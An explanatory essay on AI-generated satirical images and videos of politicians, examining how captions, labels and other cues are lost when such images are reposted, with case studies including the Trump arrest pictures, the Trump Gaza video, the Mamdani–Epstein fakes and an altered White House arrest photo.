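# Synthetic images of politicians: when satire is taken as real

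## What makes an image readable as satire, and how that is lost

People have ridiculed politicians in invented pictures, mostly drawings, for centuries. Generative AI, software that produces pictures, video or text on request, lets anyone make the same kind of joke look like a photograph or film, such as a minister asleep on a heap of banknotes or a president in handcuffs. Many viewers then see the picture without the caption or account name that marked it as a joke, and some think it shows a real event.

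A *synthetic image* is a picture or video made or substantially altered with generative AI. A *deepfake* is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, but definitions of this word vary. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI in political messaging, lists uses ranging from non-consensual images of people to everything that generative AI produces. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) limits the word to footage in which software swaps a face or body or refits it to different audio. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the research programme AlgoSoc, covers content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", so it depends partly on the viewer.

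*Satire* is ridicule of people or institutions by exaggeration or invention, and it works only if the audience sees that it is not a report. *Parody* is satire that imitates a recognisable form or person, such as a campaign advert. The News Literacy Project's *5 Types of Misinformation Poster* (2024) similarly defines satire as humour or exaggeration that mocks a person, organisation or policy, but lists it as a type of misinformation, alongside fabricated content. The list derives from Claire Wardle's work at First Draft, a non-profit that studied misleading content online, and many people objected to the inclusion of satire. First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder* defends including it because some people call their rumours satire to get past fact-checkers, and because honest jokes lose the signs that they are jokes as they are shared.

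A viewer of a synthetic joke therefore has to work out whether a camera recorded what they see and whether somebody is joking. An *AI label*, a notice that someone made or altered the content with AI, covers only the first question. A *satire label*, of the kind that Facebook once tested and Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) favoured, covers only the second.

### Why a realistic joke needs help from outside the picture

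A drawn caricature is visibly not a photograph, wherever someone reposts it. People who see a president drawn with a crocodile's tail may miss the cartoonist's point or mistake irony for praise, but they are unlikely to believe the scene happened. A photorealistic joke looks like a press photograph, often because the joke depends on that resemblance, so viewers have to learn from something else that no photographer was there.

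Early AI video accidentally gave viewers some help in recognizing satire. The "uncanny faces, rubbery physics" that anlen and Cizek describe in *How AI Ate Satire* made it look like an animation experiment, whereas the output of OpenAI's Sora 2, released in September 2025, resembled live footage. Some makers had come to like the grainy, glitchy look of app-made deepfakes and treated it as part of the absurdity, according to Ajder and Glick's *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* (2021). Satirists can still choose that look, but the tools no longer produce it by default. When Stanusch and colleagues examined top search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025, they classed over 80% of the AI content as photorealistic. Their study covered a few days of results in three European countries and did not sample satire specifically, so it is better evidence of the general style of AI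 content than of the style of jokes.

### The cues, and what copying does to them

A *framing cue* is anything that helps a viewer understand how an image is meant to be taken. The main cue inside the picture is absurd content. The cues around it are the caption, the account name, the venue and any label. Viewers also need shared knowledge from outside the post, such as that the minister hates flying or that The Onion is a joke newspaper. First Draft counted 60 satirical sites on Wikipedia's list in September 2020 and doubted that readers could name many besides The Onion.

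Print and broadcasting supply several of these cues at once. A newspaper's layout shows readers where the cartoons begin, and a television host can introduce a sketch with a raised eyebrow. A social media feed shows jokes and news reports in the same format.

A cue that marks something as satire may be weak even when it is intact. In 2019 a Republican operative built a parody of Joe Biden's campaign website, with a notice at the bottom of the page identifying it as a parody. When Biden's campaign began, Google ranked the parody above the real site. The venue can also fail as a cue, at least with a regulator. Italy banned deepfakes of the news presenter Enrico Mentana even though they had appeared on a satirical television programme, according to PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30 day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes*. Mentana objected that the fakes used a newsreader's professional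 role to introduce invented news items.

Satirists also have a reason to leave cues out. Ajder and Glick say that an explicit label may ruin the joke, while a subtle one may mislead. They contrast two artists. Stephanie Lepp made deepfakes of public figures, such as the US Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh, reckoning with their own conduct. She added watermarks and disclaimers because she thought viewers could know a video was fake and still feel its force. Bill Posters, whose deepfakes show celebrities and politicians boasting of manipulating people, preferred no introductory text because he thought it would weaken the effect.

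*Context stripping* is the loss of framing cues when someone copies, crops, re-uploads or recaptions an image. Each operation does different damage.

| Cue | Screenshot of the post | Crop to the picture | Re-upload by another account | New caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd content | Stays | Stays unless the cut removes it | Stays | Stays, but the new words may explain it away |
| Original caption | Stays if inside the frame | Goes | Goes unless the new poster copies it | Goes, or sits below the new one |
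| Account name | Stays if inside the frame | Goes | The new poster's name replaces it | Stays only if the original post remains attached |
| Platform's label | Stays if inside the frame | Goes | Goes unless the platform or poster adds it again | Stays only if the original post remains attached |
| Venue | Mostly goes | Goes | Changes | The new words may suggest a different one |
| Shared knowledge | Depends on the new audience | Depends on the new audience | Depends on the new audience | Depends on the new audience |

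Image files can also carry *provenance data*, information about the image's origin that is stored in the metadata or hidden in the pixels. Some kinds survive copying better than others, but few viewers look at any of them.

*A normative framework for sharing information online*, by the philosophers Sullivan and Alfano, distinguishes two kinds of fidelity. A digital copy has near-perfect *linguistic fidelity* because it preserves the author's exact words. But its *semantic fidelity* can decay as each new group encounters a remark meant for someone else and uses it differently. The same is true of pictures. Screenshots also make it harder to trace a message back to its source.

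Alfano and Klein (2019), in *Trust in a Social and Digital World*, take up Sullivan's argument that a later recipient may reasonably receive a joke as testimony, and infer that social networks can turn jokes into lies. "Lies" seems too strong, since this can happen even when everyone who shares the joke is honest. The mistake can be reasonable because later viewers have less evidence that the image is a joke, and they need not be more gullible than the first viewer.

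Satire can be passed off as news without AI. Before the 2017 French election, the satirical site Le Gorafi wrote that the candidate Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands. Partisan Facebook pages then presented the claim as news and attached footage of Macron wiping his hands during a factory visit. The videos went viral, and a worker at another factory challenged Macron to shake his "dirty, working class hands". First Draft treats the episode as a deliberate tactic. The pages were lucky to have footage that made the joke look like fact, but a photorealistic image needs no such footage because it already looks like evidence.

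### One joke, four reposts

In an invented example, a parody account called Tarmac Tatler posts a synthetic photograph of a transport minister stepping out of a helicopter onto a road full of potholes. A road sign at the left edge gives 2094 as the completion date for repairs. The caption reads "Minister inspects roads from a safe height. AI-made satire", and the platform has added an AI label.

1. A follower passes the post on with the share button and adds "too true". The original sits inside the new post with its name, caption and label. A new viewer who reads the smaller print can still know both that the picture is synthetic and that it is a joke. This viewer lacks only the habit of Tarmac Tatler's followers, who have seen forty such pictures and expect another.

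2. Someone takes a screenshot and sends it to a family group chat. The frame catches the picture and the account name but misses the caption and the label. The name and the road sign still suggest a joke, and a relative who wonders can search for the account. Nothing now says that AI made the picture. It could be a stunt with a lookalike.

3. A cousin crops the picture to the minister and the helicopter, because the sign was too small to read on a phone, and posts it to a town forum with the words "Is this what we pay for?" The new viewer has a realistic picture of a plausible event and a sincere complaint about it. From the post itself they can know only that somebody in town is cross.

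4. A large political page re-uploads the crop under a sentence in the style of a news report: the minister flew eleven kilometres to a road inspection on Tuesday. The picture has framing cues again, and they are false. To find the error a viewer needs facts from elsewhere, such as the minister's diary or other photographs of that Tuesday.

Professional fact-checkers also rely on such outside facts. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that the centre recognised a fake video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party because a real statement of that kind would have caused an outcry in the international press. This inference is sound for a major diplomatic event but much weaker for a short helicopter trip, because reporters might well have ignored a real one.

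### Two separate mistakes

The second repost kept a hint of the joke but didn't mention the AI. A repost can also disclose the AI but lose any sign of the joke.

| | Recognised as a joke | Not recognised as a joke |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised as synthetic** | A viewer laughs at a face-swap that puts two Indian opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene about failure | A viewer takes a mocking AI picture of a candidate as an angel for a supporter's tribute |
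| **Not recognised as synthetic** | A viewer takes a fake clip of Tom Cruise imitating a snapping turtle for the actor fooling about | A viewer believes the helicopter story after the fourth repost |

The Bollywood face-swap is one of the cases Daepp and colleagues collected. The visual effects artist Chris Ume and the impersonator Miles Fisher made the Cruise clips, which appeared in 2021 on an account named DeepTomCruise. Ajder and Glick report that some people thought the clips were authentic once they circulated more widely. Those people may also have seen the humour, and probably did in the material about snapping turtles, but this is a guess.

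An AI label can correct only the mistake in the bottom row. If the cropped helicopter picture is labelled, the viewer stops believing in the flight but may now conclude that the minister's enemies tried to pass off a forgery. The viewer has then moved up one cell but still doesn't know that the picture was meant as a joke.

All four cells describe viewers, so a single picture can fall into every one of them at once. "Obviously satire" is therefore a claim about an audience, and it could be true of Tarmac Tatler's followers but false of the town forum. It also matters when someone makes the claim. According to *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*, from WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, "just joking" increasingly serves as an excuse after a video has spread and done harm. Even if a maker sincerely meant a joke, the forum may have taken it as real, so the forum's mistake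 does not prove that the maker meant to deceive.

### Poe's law

Internet users call part of this problem Poe's law. In 2005, during an argument about creationism on Christianforums.com, a user named Nathan Poe wrote that "without a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor" someone would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. A 1983 Usenet post had already recommended the sideways smile for the same reason, but the idea became known by Poe's name, and people now apply it to extreme views of any kind.

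Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, distinguishes several claims that people call Poe's Law. The weakest is that some readers will always mistake parodies of religious extremism for sincerity. Aikin calls this a truism about indirect speech, because irony depends on assumptions that speaker and audience share, and an audience that shares too few of them cannot tell what the speaker meant. A stronger version is that for every parody page there is a sincere page at least as extreme. It follows that, without overt cues, a reader cannot tell from the content which kind of page it is. This last version matters most for images stripped of those cues. Aikin aims to clarify what people assert when they invoke the law, and does not argue that any version is true.

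The content of a synthetic image can make clear that it isn't a photograph, as when a candidate has wings, but it may not show whether the image is meant as mockery. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that admiring pictures of politicians as superheroes or angels were surprisingly common. Without a caption, a picture that mocks a politician by showing them as an angel therefore looks much like a sincere one.

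Overt cues do not always prevent satire from being taken as real either. Christopher Blair started a satirical Facebook page in 2016 to make fun of far-right ideas. He put 14 disclaimers on it, including "Nothing on this page is real", but found that people kept coming back however obviously fake the stories became. Because a story can appear in someone's feed without the page's disclaimers, it is unclear which readers ignored the warning and which never saw it.

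### Soft fakes, deep fakes and deep roasts

Researchers have tried to sort political images by how openly artificial they are. They often contrast *soft fakes*, openly artificial images that flatter a politician, with deep fakes that deceive in order to harm. Daepp and colleagues, who credit the term "soft fakes" to Chowdhury, built a fuller scheme from 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. In Taiwan they interviewed "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India they also interviewed people who make political content, including influencers and consultants.

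Satire does not fit the two-way contrast, because ridicule can be both derogatory and openly artificial. The study therefore classifies each image by whether it promotes or denigrates its subject and whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden. Soft fakes are promotional and obvious. *Auth fakes* are promotional and hidden, such as a candidate's authorised speech dubbed into another language. Deep fakes, in this narrower sense, are derogatory and hidden. Most satire falls into the fourth category, *deep roasts*, which are derogatory and obvious. Examples include the Bollywood face-swap and a TikTok filter that let Taiwanese users portray a presidential candidate as angry and off-putting.

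The Indian creators had practical reasons for making their fakes obvious. They feared defamation charges and losing the reputation that brought them work, and they thought they lost little by being open. "We purposefully made it more cartoony," the consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said of a soft fake, adding that people who grasp the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". The interviews are good evidence of what makers intend but poor evidence of what viewers understand, since the interviewees were largely experts or elites. The paper itself calls for research on audiences.

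The word "obvious" creates the same difficulty in this scheme as it does in "obviously satire". Creators sometimes made the use of AI obvious with a watermark or label, and more often with a cartoonish or hyperrealistic style. Cropping may remove a label, but it usually leaves the style intact. If only the label makes the use of AI obvious, losing it can turn a deep roast into a deep fake for the next viewer, even though the image of the politician hasn't changed. A deadpan parody that hides its use of AI fits the scheme badly from the start, because the scheme considers whether the AI is visible but not, separately, whether the joke is.

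Wack and colleagues sort images by realism instead of openness. Their "foefakes" are unrealistic and negative, such as a rival shown as Darth Vader, and their creators often call them satire. Their "darkfakes" are realistic and negative, and the name is meant to suggest malicious intent. The two schemes classify a realistic, clearly labeled parody differently. Daepp and colleagues count it as a deep roast until it loses the label, while under the realism test it is a darkfake from the moment it is posted, even with the label.

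## The Trump arrest images and the Trump Gaza video

In March 2023, New York prosecutors seemed close to charging Donald Trump over a hush-money payment. No sitting or former US president had faced criminal charges before, and many people were imagining his arrest, "some gleefully", as BuzzFeed News put it. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used the AI image generator Midjourney to create pictures of the arrest and posted them on Twitter. Two years later, a pair of film-makers used AI to make a video of a gilded Trump resort in Gaza, and Trump posted it. People who came across a single arrest picture could easily miss that it was synthetic. Hardly anyone could mistake the Gaza video for real footage, but many viewers had no way of knowing it was meant as a joke.

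### The arrest pictures

Higgins's thread began on 20 March with the words "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest." Readers could infer that the scenes were invented, because the arrest hadn't happened yet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) counted the sentence as disclosure, which seems fair. But Higgins didn't mention AI in it, and according to The Decoder it accompanied only two of the 50 pictures. Anyone who saved a picture and posted it elsewhere lost the sentence, whether or not they meant to mislead.

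Higgins had also asked Midjourney to make the images look like journalism, a resemblance that makes a caption necessary. Poynter (2023), a US journalism institute, printed one of his prompts: "Donald Trump falling over while getting arrested. Fibonacci Spiral. News footage." The spiral is a guide to composition that photographers sometimes use.

The order of the pictures was also a cue. According to the Washington Examiner, they moved from the arrest to the family's reaction and life in prison, then became a version of the prison film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Anyone who followed the story as far as the jailbreak would know it was fictional, but a single picture of Trump among police officers could pass for a news photograph in a week when an arrest seemed likely.

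The thread may not have been satire. Higgins said he did not intend "any clever criticism", and told an interviewer quoted in the Portland Press Herald, "I was just mucking about", expecting perhaps five retweets. The pictures were openly invented and many people found them funny, but Higgins did not set out to ridicule anybody, and a stranger looking at a copy could not have known that either.

Higgins's posts had nearly 5 million views within two days. The Decoder wrote of more than five million people, but one person can account for several views. The figure counts views of his own posts, where viewers could find the opening caption, so it does not show how many people saw copies without the caption or how many believed them. The Inquirer reported that arrest pictures had gone viral across social media that Monday and Tuesday, and told readers that they weren't real. Its journalists evidently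 thought some people needed to be told, but that is weaker evidence that people were fooled than a statement from someone who believed the pictures.

Viewers who looked closely could find mistakes. The Press Herald noticed that the officers' badges were blurry, and the Inquirer thought that some pictures were photorealistic while others looked more like a video game. Malformed hands had been the usual giveaway in AI images, but Higgins used version 5 of Midjourney, which drew hands much better than earlier versions. Shortly before, an account called The Infinite Dude had posted a separate arrest picture that did have malformed hands. The fact-checking site Snopes pointed out that one officer had no index finger and that Trump's fist had no visible fingers. The journalist Charlie Warzel thought that picture was over-stylised, with the usual weird hands, but found it hard not to notice how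 quickly such images were improving.

Twitter left Higgins's thread up, but by Wednesday 22 March the image generator Midjourney appeared to have banned Higgins and had blocked the word "arrested". Midjourney did not immediately answer BuzzFeed News's request for comment. The ban could not remove pictures that people had already copied, and it punished the person who had written the caption rather than those who reposted the pictures without it. Blocking a word is also a crude remedy, since a cartoonist may need it and a determined hoaxer can describe an arrest in other terms.

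### The Gaza video and its new owner

On 4 February 2025 Trump proposed that the United States take over the Gaza Strip and that Palestinians resettle elsewhere. Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen run EyeMix Visuals, a Los Angeles company that makes commercials partly with AI, according to NBC Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators*. They were testing AI software and had given themselves eight hours to make a video, but they had no subject until they heard Trump's proposal on a television in the background. Avital told NBC News that the idea was to "do a little satire."

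The Gaza video lasts about 30 seconds. It opens on children and armed men walking through ruins, then moves to a resort city that The Daily Dot's *Trump’s AI-generated fever dream for Gaza Strip infuriates supporters* compared to a mix of Dubai and Cancún. Elon Musk throws dollar bills in the air on a beach, and bearded dancers wear bikinis. A giant golden statue of Trump stands over the city, and a gift shop sells smaller versions of it. The Independent transcribed the song, whose lyrics include "no more tunnels, no more fear".

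Avital called the plan a "megalomaniac idea" in a Guardian interview reported by The Jerusalem Post. On this account, the video ridicules the proposal by showing it succeeding completely. Viewers may take this kind of satire as sincere, because developers also advertise resorts with golden light and cheerful songs. The bearded dancers are the clearest hint of mockery, but a viewer could mistake even them for an oddity of AI video.

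Nobody has fully explained how the video reached Trump. Its makers posted it but soon removed it, according to BBC News' *Creator of viral AI Trump Gaza video warns of possible dangers*. They also reportedly showed it to the actor Mel Gibson, who told them he had shared some of their other work with people close to Trump but denied passing on this video. Trump posted it on Truth Social, his own social network, late on 25 February, three weeks after the announcement. Avital said this happened "without our consent or knowledge".

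Trump posted the video, which mocked him, with its images and song unchanged. When a politician posts a flattering picture of his own plan, viewers will normally take it as promotion. Pickett, in *No more tunnels, no more fear, Trump Gaza is finally here*, described the video as the work of artificial intelligence and the post as "advertising his postwar Gaza proposal". "Advertising" is a reasonable description of the post, but it would be a mistaken description of the video, whose makers say they meant the opposite.

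Avital described the problem in much the same way, saying that satire "depends what context you bring to it", and the video came with none. Some of Trump's supporters were disgusted, and The Daily Dot quoted one who wrote "This is filth". Their anger makes most sense if they took the video for Trump's sincere vision. The New Arab's *'Trump Gaza' video creators say it was made for satire, not propaganda* describes widespread outrage and mockery, and some of the people making fun of the golden statue probably didn't know they were repeating the makers' own joke. Trump may have missed the ridicule, or seen it and liked the statue anyway.

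There is some reason to doubt the makers. They explained themselves only after the video had spread, and WITNESS warns that "just joking" becomes a convenient excuse at that point. The video also began as a software test, and it brought attention to a company that sells such work. But satire seems more likely, because the bearded dancers and the gift shop are hard to explain as sincere promotion, and Avital gave several outlets the same story.

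An AI label would have done little to show that the video was satire. NBC News accurately marked the stills it published "AI GENERATED", but this made the joke no clearer. Avital told BBC News that the clip showed the danger of AI's ability to make highly convincing fakes, though the problem was hardly that people believed it was real. In Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video*, Avital went further and called for a ban on AI for political purposes, which would have covered the satire as well as Trump's use of it.

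### A satire notice in the profile

On 1 November 2026 an X account named @sa10nee posted a picture that appeared to show Malia Obama, former president Barack Obama's elder daughter, kissing a woman in a Los Angeles street. The account captioned it like celebrity news, writing that Obama "was spotted" and looked shocked when she realised someone was taking a picture. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published the next day, found a hidden watermark from OpenAI's tools and noted that the account's bio calls it a satire account.

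The post was misleading as published, and its caption even supplies a reason for the startled expression. Someone scrolling through X sees the account's name, which isn't obviously comic, but has to open the profile to read the bio. The joke is also hard to identify, since the picture ridicules no opinion or conduct and Obama holds no office, so calling it satire relies on the account's own description. Lead Stories searched for news coverage, found none, and reasoned that outlets would probably have published a real photograph. Chiu used the same kind of outside evidence in Taiwan, and it is fairly strong for a celebrity. Lead Stories did not document any copies of the post or anyone who believed it.

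A German TikTok video looks even less like satire, though its account also carried a notice in its profile: "All videos are satire and do not contain any real statements whatsoever." The video, which had over 360,000 views, showed Chancellor Friedrich Merz while an AI-generated voice announced that the government had fixed petrol at €3 a litre. The actual price was €1.64. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found several accounts with similar videos and classed them as a content farm, an operation that produces material cheaply and in bulk. Eva Maitland of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, thought the motive was more likely to be income than persuasion. DW regards the notice as a way for accounts to protect themselves. Some commenters treated such videos as jokes, but many took them seriously.

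These two cases show that an image's coming from a satirical account is weaker evidence of a joke than fact-checkers' headlines sometimes suggest. Fact-checkers can establish where an image came from and what the account calls itself, but not whether there was a joke that viewers missed.

### A comedian's news clip in Australia

A clearer joke circulated in the state of Victoria in June 2026. The broadcaster 7 News had filmed the premier, Jacinta Allan, knocking on doors in her constituency. In an altered version, a man at one door swears at her, orders her off the property and suggests that she install another machete bin, a jibe at the state's bins for surrendered machetes. Banfield (2026), in *Premier's sweary doorstop confrontation is fake*, traced this version to an Australian creator known for satire. The creator's YouTube biography quotes George Costanza from the sitcom *Seinfeld*,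 "It's not a lie if you believe it", and mentions acting and comedy.

Copies shared on social media left out the biography but kept the news footage. Because most of the clip was genuine, viewers who followed the usual advice to look for a trusted broadcaster would have trusted it more. The visible mistakes were small. A bush jumped from one side of the door to the other, and shoes and a pot plant replaced a bench. Banfield takes these as signs of AI or some other digital editing, so the use of AI is likely but not certain.

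Unlike the arrest pictures, this case includes viewers stating what they believe. One Facebook user wrote, "Well done young man …you deserve a medal," which could be someone playing along. Another wrote, "I saw this on the news. It's not AI. It actually happened", which is much harder to read that way. The commenter may have been remembering the real 7 News report, though that is a guess. A website associated with the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones then quoted the exchange as fact, under a headline about a citizen confronting a "Left-Wing Politician".

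Some satirists put a false source inside the picture. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that a satire account had first published an apparent report by Canada's public broadcaster, the CBC, on a poll in which 89% of Canadians blamed Trump for their country's struggling economy. AI detectors suggested that the image was synthetic. In October, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that an apparent screenshot of a White House post, with a picture of Trump in a sauna with five bare-chested men, also came from a satire account. When people share such pictures without the satirist's name, the false source's name can still be visible.

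Knowing who made an image helps in deciding whether to call it satire. *Image of a leather-clad Albanese at Mardi Gras is an AI fake* (Atkinson, 2026) describes a picture of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, marching through Sydney in tight leather. Many commenters seemed to believe it was real. Early versions had the logo of Grok, X's AI tool, in the corner, but Atkinson did not identify who made the picture or why, so it may have begun as a joke, a smear or an idle experiment.

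### From comic video to solemn still

Taking one frame from a video removes more context than cropping an image does. On 25 July 2026, a YouTube channel called Mr. Newberger's AI Funnies posted a video of Trump fighting sleep at the White House Correspondents' Dinner, an annual press event held the day before. The video had silly music and snoring noises, and YouTube labelled it "Made with AI". Three days later, a Facebook page called VoteBlueCoalition posted a still of Trump slumped with his mouth open. In the caption, the writer said their father had lived in a nursing home and added, "I've seen this look before".

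The stills had none of the video's snoring, music or exaggerated struggle, and they also lacked its label and the channel's name. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, calls them "slightly more believable" than the video. This makes them a good example of absurdity that is visible only as a video plays, since in a still the sleepy man who overacts just looks like a tired man at a dinner.

The real event made the fake more believable. Thompson notes that Trump's eyes appeared closed or downcast at some points in genuine footage, though he never slumped sideways, and the fake reproduced details such as the folds of the backdrop and the lights in the goblets. An AI detector did not classify a clip of the video as AI-generated and gave it a deepfake score of only 65.1%, so the YouTube notice was better evidence that the video was fake.

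The Facebook page's caption comments on the fake scene as if it were real. Whoever wrote it may have believed the picture, or may have known it was fake and not cared. Either way, the page presented a joke to its readers as an observation about Trump's health.

### The Mamdani pictures

The images in the most damaging of these cases kept part of their maker's name. On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released millions of pages from its files on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They included a 2009 email that placed the film director Mira Nair, mother of New York's mayor Zohran Mamdani, at a party in the home of Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell. Within days an X account called DFF posted synthetic photographs of Mamdani as a baby or child with Nair and Epstein. Some also showed former president Bill Clinton and other famous men.

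X labelled DFF a parody account, and the account's profile described an "AI-powered meme engine that turns stupidity into content". The captions made the parody less obvious. Someone who believed the picture was real could have written either of two that Factcheck Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking group, records: one named the people in the picture and then called three of them terrorists, and the other read "Tricks to the trade of becoming a successful politician in America".

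The maker later pointed to another cue, writing "Damn you guys failed" and adding that they had made Mamdani a baby on purpose, which would make the picture 34 years old. Full Fact's *Pictures of a young Zohran Mamdani with Jeffrey Epstein aren’t real* points out that Mamdani was 18 at the time of the party. A viewer needs to know both the date of the email and the mayor's age to catch the error. Even then, the error only shows that the picture wasn't taken at that party, and someone who assumed that the families had met in 1991 would see no contradiction.

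DFF had also put its initials on the pictures, in one of them on Clinton's shirt, where a monogram might go. CBS News' *Images of NYC Mayor Mamdani with Jeffrey Epstein are AI-generated* calls the pictures "clearly watermarked as AI", but this refers to a signal that Google's software can detect and people can't see. People could see only the three initials, which would mean nothing to anyone who didn't know the account.

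On 1 February Alex Jones posted a video that used one of the pictures, including its initials, to support a claim that Mamdani might be Epstein's illegitimate son. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, used the initials to trace the picture to DFF. The claim is false because the mayor's father is Mahmood Mamdani, a professor at Columbia University. CBS News also found a rumour that Nair's first husband, the photographer Mitch Epstein, was related to Jeffrey Epstein, but found no evidence for it.

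Factcheck Lab found copies of the pictures in Chinese-language posts, some of which kept more of the original cues than others. Two copies carried notices that the image was altered or AI-generated. A member of a Facebook group for bargain hunters and food lovers in Brisbane presented another picture as genuine and credited the information to "DFF", making the account's name look like a source.

### Views, comments and belief

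AFP's *AI, manipulated images falsely link some US politicians with Epstein* (2026) reports that NewsGuard counted more than 21 million views on X for seven fake images linking politicians to Epstein. The total covers more than the DFF pictures and includes views from people who laughed, scrolled past or came to object. The Chinese-language copies had smaller audiences. One of the labelled posts had 5,151 views, and the Brisbane post had 96 reactions and 12 shares.

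Better evidence comes from what people did with an image. Jones offered a picture as proof, which shows that the joke reached an audience as fact, but not that Jones believed it. Full Fact says that many people who reshared the Mamdani pictures "appear to think they are genuine", but it judged this from reading posts and gives no count. The clearest believer in any of these cases is a single Australian commenter who insisted that the confrontation "actually happened". Fact-checkers also choose images that they expect to mislead, so their files cannot show what share of satire is mistaken for fact.

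| Case | Original cues | Cues lost | Who removed them | False belief | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump arrest pictures | Opening caption; jailbreak story | Both, when a picture travels alone | Unidentified reposters | Police had arrested Trump | Indirect: views and press corrections |
| Trump Gaza video | Absurd details; makers' identity | Makers' identity | Unknown; Trump's post then supplied a new sender | The makers were promoting the plan | Reactions that treat it as sincere promotion |
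| Malia Obama picture | Satire notice in the bio | None; the post itself never had one | Nobody | A photographer caught a real kiss | None documented |
| Merz petrol video | Satire notice in the profile | None; the video itself never had one | Nobody | Petrol would cost €3 a litre | Many comments that take such videos seriously |
| Jacinta Allan clip | Comedian's account and biography | Both | Reposters | A voter swore at the premier | Explicit comments; an article that reported it as fact |
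| Trump asleep at dinner | Comic sound and movement; AI label; channel name | All of them | VoteBlueCoalition or an earlier copier | Trump slumped over asleep | A caption that treats the scene as real |
| Mamdani pictures | Parody label; profile; initials | Parody label and profile | Jones and other reposters | Mamdani knew Epstein as a child, or was his son | Use as proof; Full Fact's reading of reposts |

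## Realistic fakes posted by the White House and by election campaigns

Alex Jones and the Facebook pages shared other people's jokes without the cues that marked them as jokes. The false picture of an arrested woman that the White House posted on X on 22 January 2026 never had such cues. It showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, weeping with her hands behind her back, though she had not wept. When reporters asked about the picture, the White House referred them to a post in which a spokesman had written that "the memes will continue".

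Candidates and their allies also published realistic fakes before the November 2026 midterm elections for the US Congress. Several of these adverts were comic, but their sponsors rarely defended them as comedy.

### The arrest photograph

The Sunday before, protesters had interrupted a service at Cities Church in St Paul, where a pastor is also a local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Agents arrested Levy Armstrong and at least two others on the Thursday. The attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced the arrest on X at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time. At 10:21 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong looking calm in front of a person with a badge. At 10:54 the White House posted what seemed to be the same photograph, but with tears running down her face. The times come from *White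 House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

The digital rights group EFF says the alteration also darkened her skin. Text on the White House version called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots".

The two pictures are the best evidence of the alteration. The badge hangs in the same position in both, and the same lights shine through the curtain beside her head, so they cannot be photographs of two different moments. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) describes image searches that found no copy of the weeping version older than the White House post. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was at the arrest, said nobody cried.

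The next day Levy Armstrong released a video her husband had shot. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that it runs for more than seven minutes, until agents lead her into a government vehicle, and that she never appears to cry. An agent who seems to be filming on a phone tells her, "It's not going to be on Twitter", and "We don't want to create a false narrative." The photograph Noem posted may have come from another camera.

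The Intercept ran the picture through Google's SynthID, which looks for a hidden mark that Google's AI tools leave in images. It first indicated that those tools had altered the picture, but further tests gave inconsistent results. One classified the image as authentic, and Google could not explain the difference. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, thought AI editing likely, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. The picture was therefore certainly altered, probably with AI. Noem had published the original 33 minutes earlier. Without it, people who doubted the tears would have had only Kushner's word until the husband's video came out.

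NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes that the altered picture looked highly realistic and carried no watermark or other sign of editing. Some X users suspected it anyway, and a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate, eventually marked it "digitally altered", according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026). Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version. The scene was plausible to viewers, a real arrest had been announced that morning, and the White House was in a position to know what had happened.

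### "The memes will continue"

Kaelan Dorr, the White House's deputy communications director, replied to the critics in a post that afternoon. He accused them of reflexively defending criminals and wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." When CBS News asked whether the photograph was altered, the press office sent a link to Dorr's post.

Dorr's reply did not answer the question or explain what the joke was, though NOTUS reasonably took it as an admission. A meme is a picture or phrase that people copy and adapt online, usually for fun but sometimes to make a point, so the word is vaguer than "satire" or "parody". In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said the reply looked like an attempt to pass the picture off as humour "like their prior cartoons", presumably to ward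 off criticism. Rand found the purpose of the arrest picture "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons.

The earlier posts were different because viewers could tell they were fake without a label. In 2025 official accounts posted synthetic pictures of Trump as the pope, a Jedi from *Star Wars* and a muscleman. It is harder to tell whether such pictures are meant as jokes, boasts or provocations, and Trump's explanations have not always helped. In April 2026 he posted a picture of himself as a Jesus-like figure, deleted it within hours after Christians objected, and said he had thought it showed him as a doctor.

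Some official posts fall in between. Two days before the arrest picture, Trump posted a synthetic image of himself holding an American flag in Greenland, with Vance and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, beside him. Nothing in the scene is physically odd, so viewers had to know that the three men had not made the trip. Most people who followed the news would have known, because a landing in Greenland would have been widely reported. Few people could have known whether the Minnesota lawyer in the arrest picture had cried.

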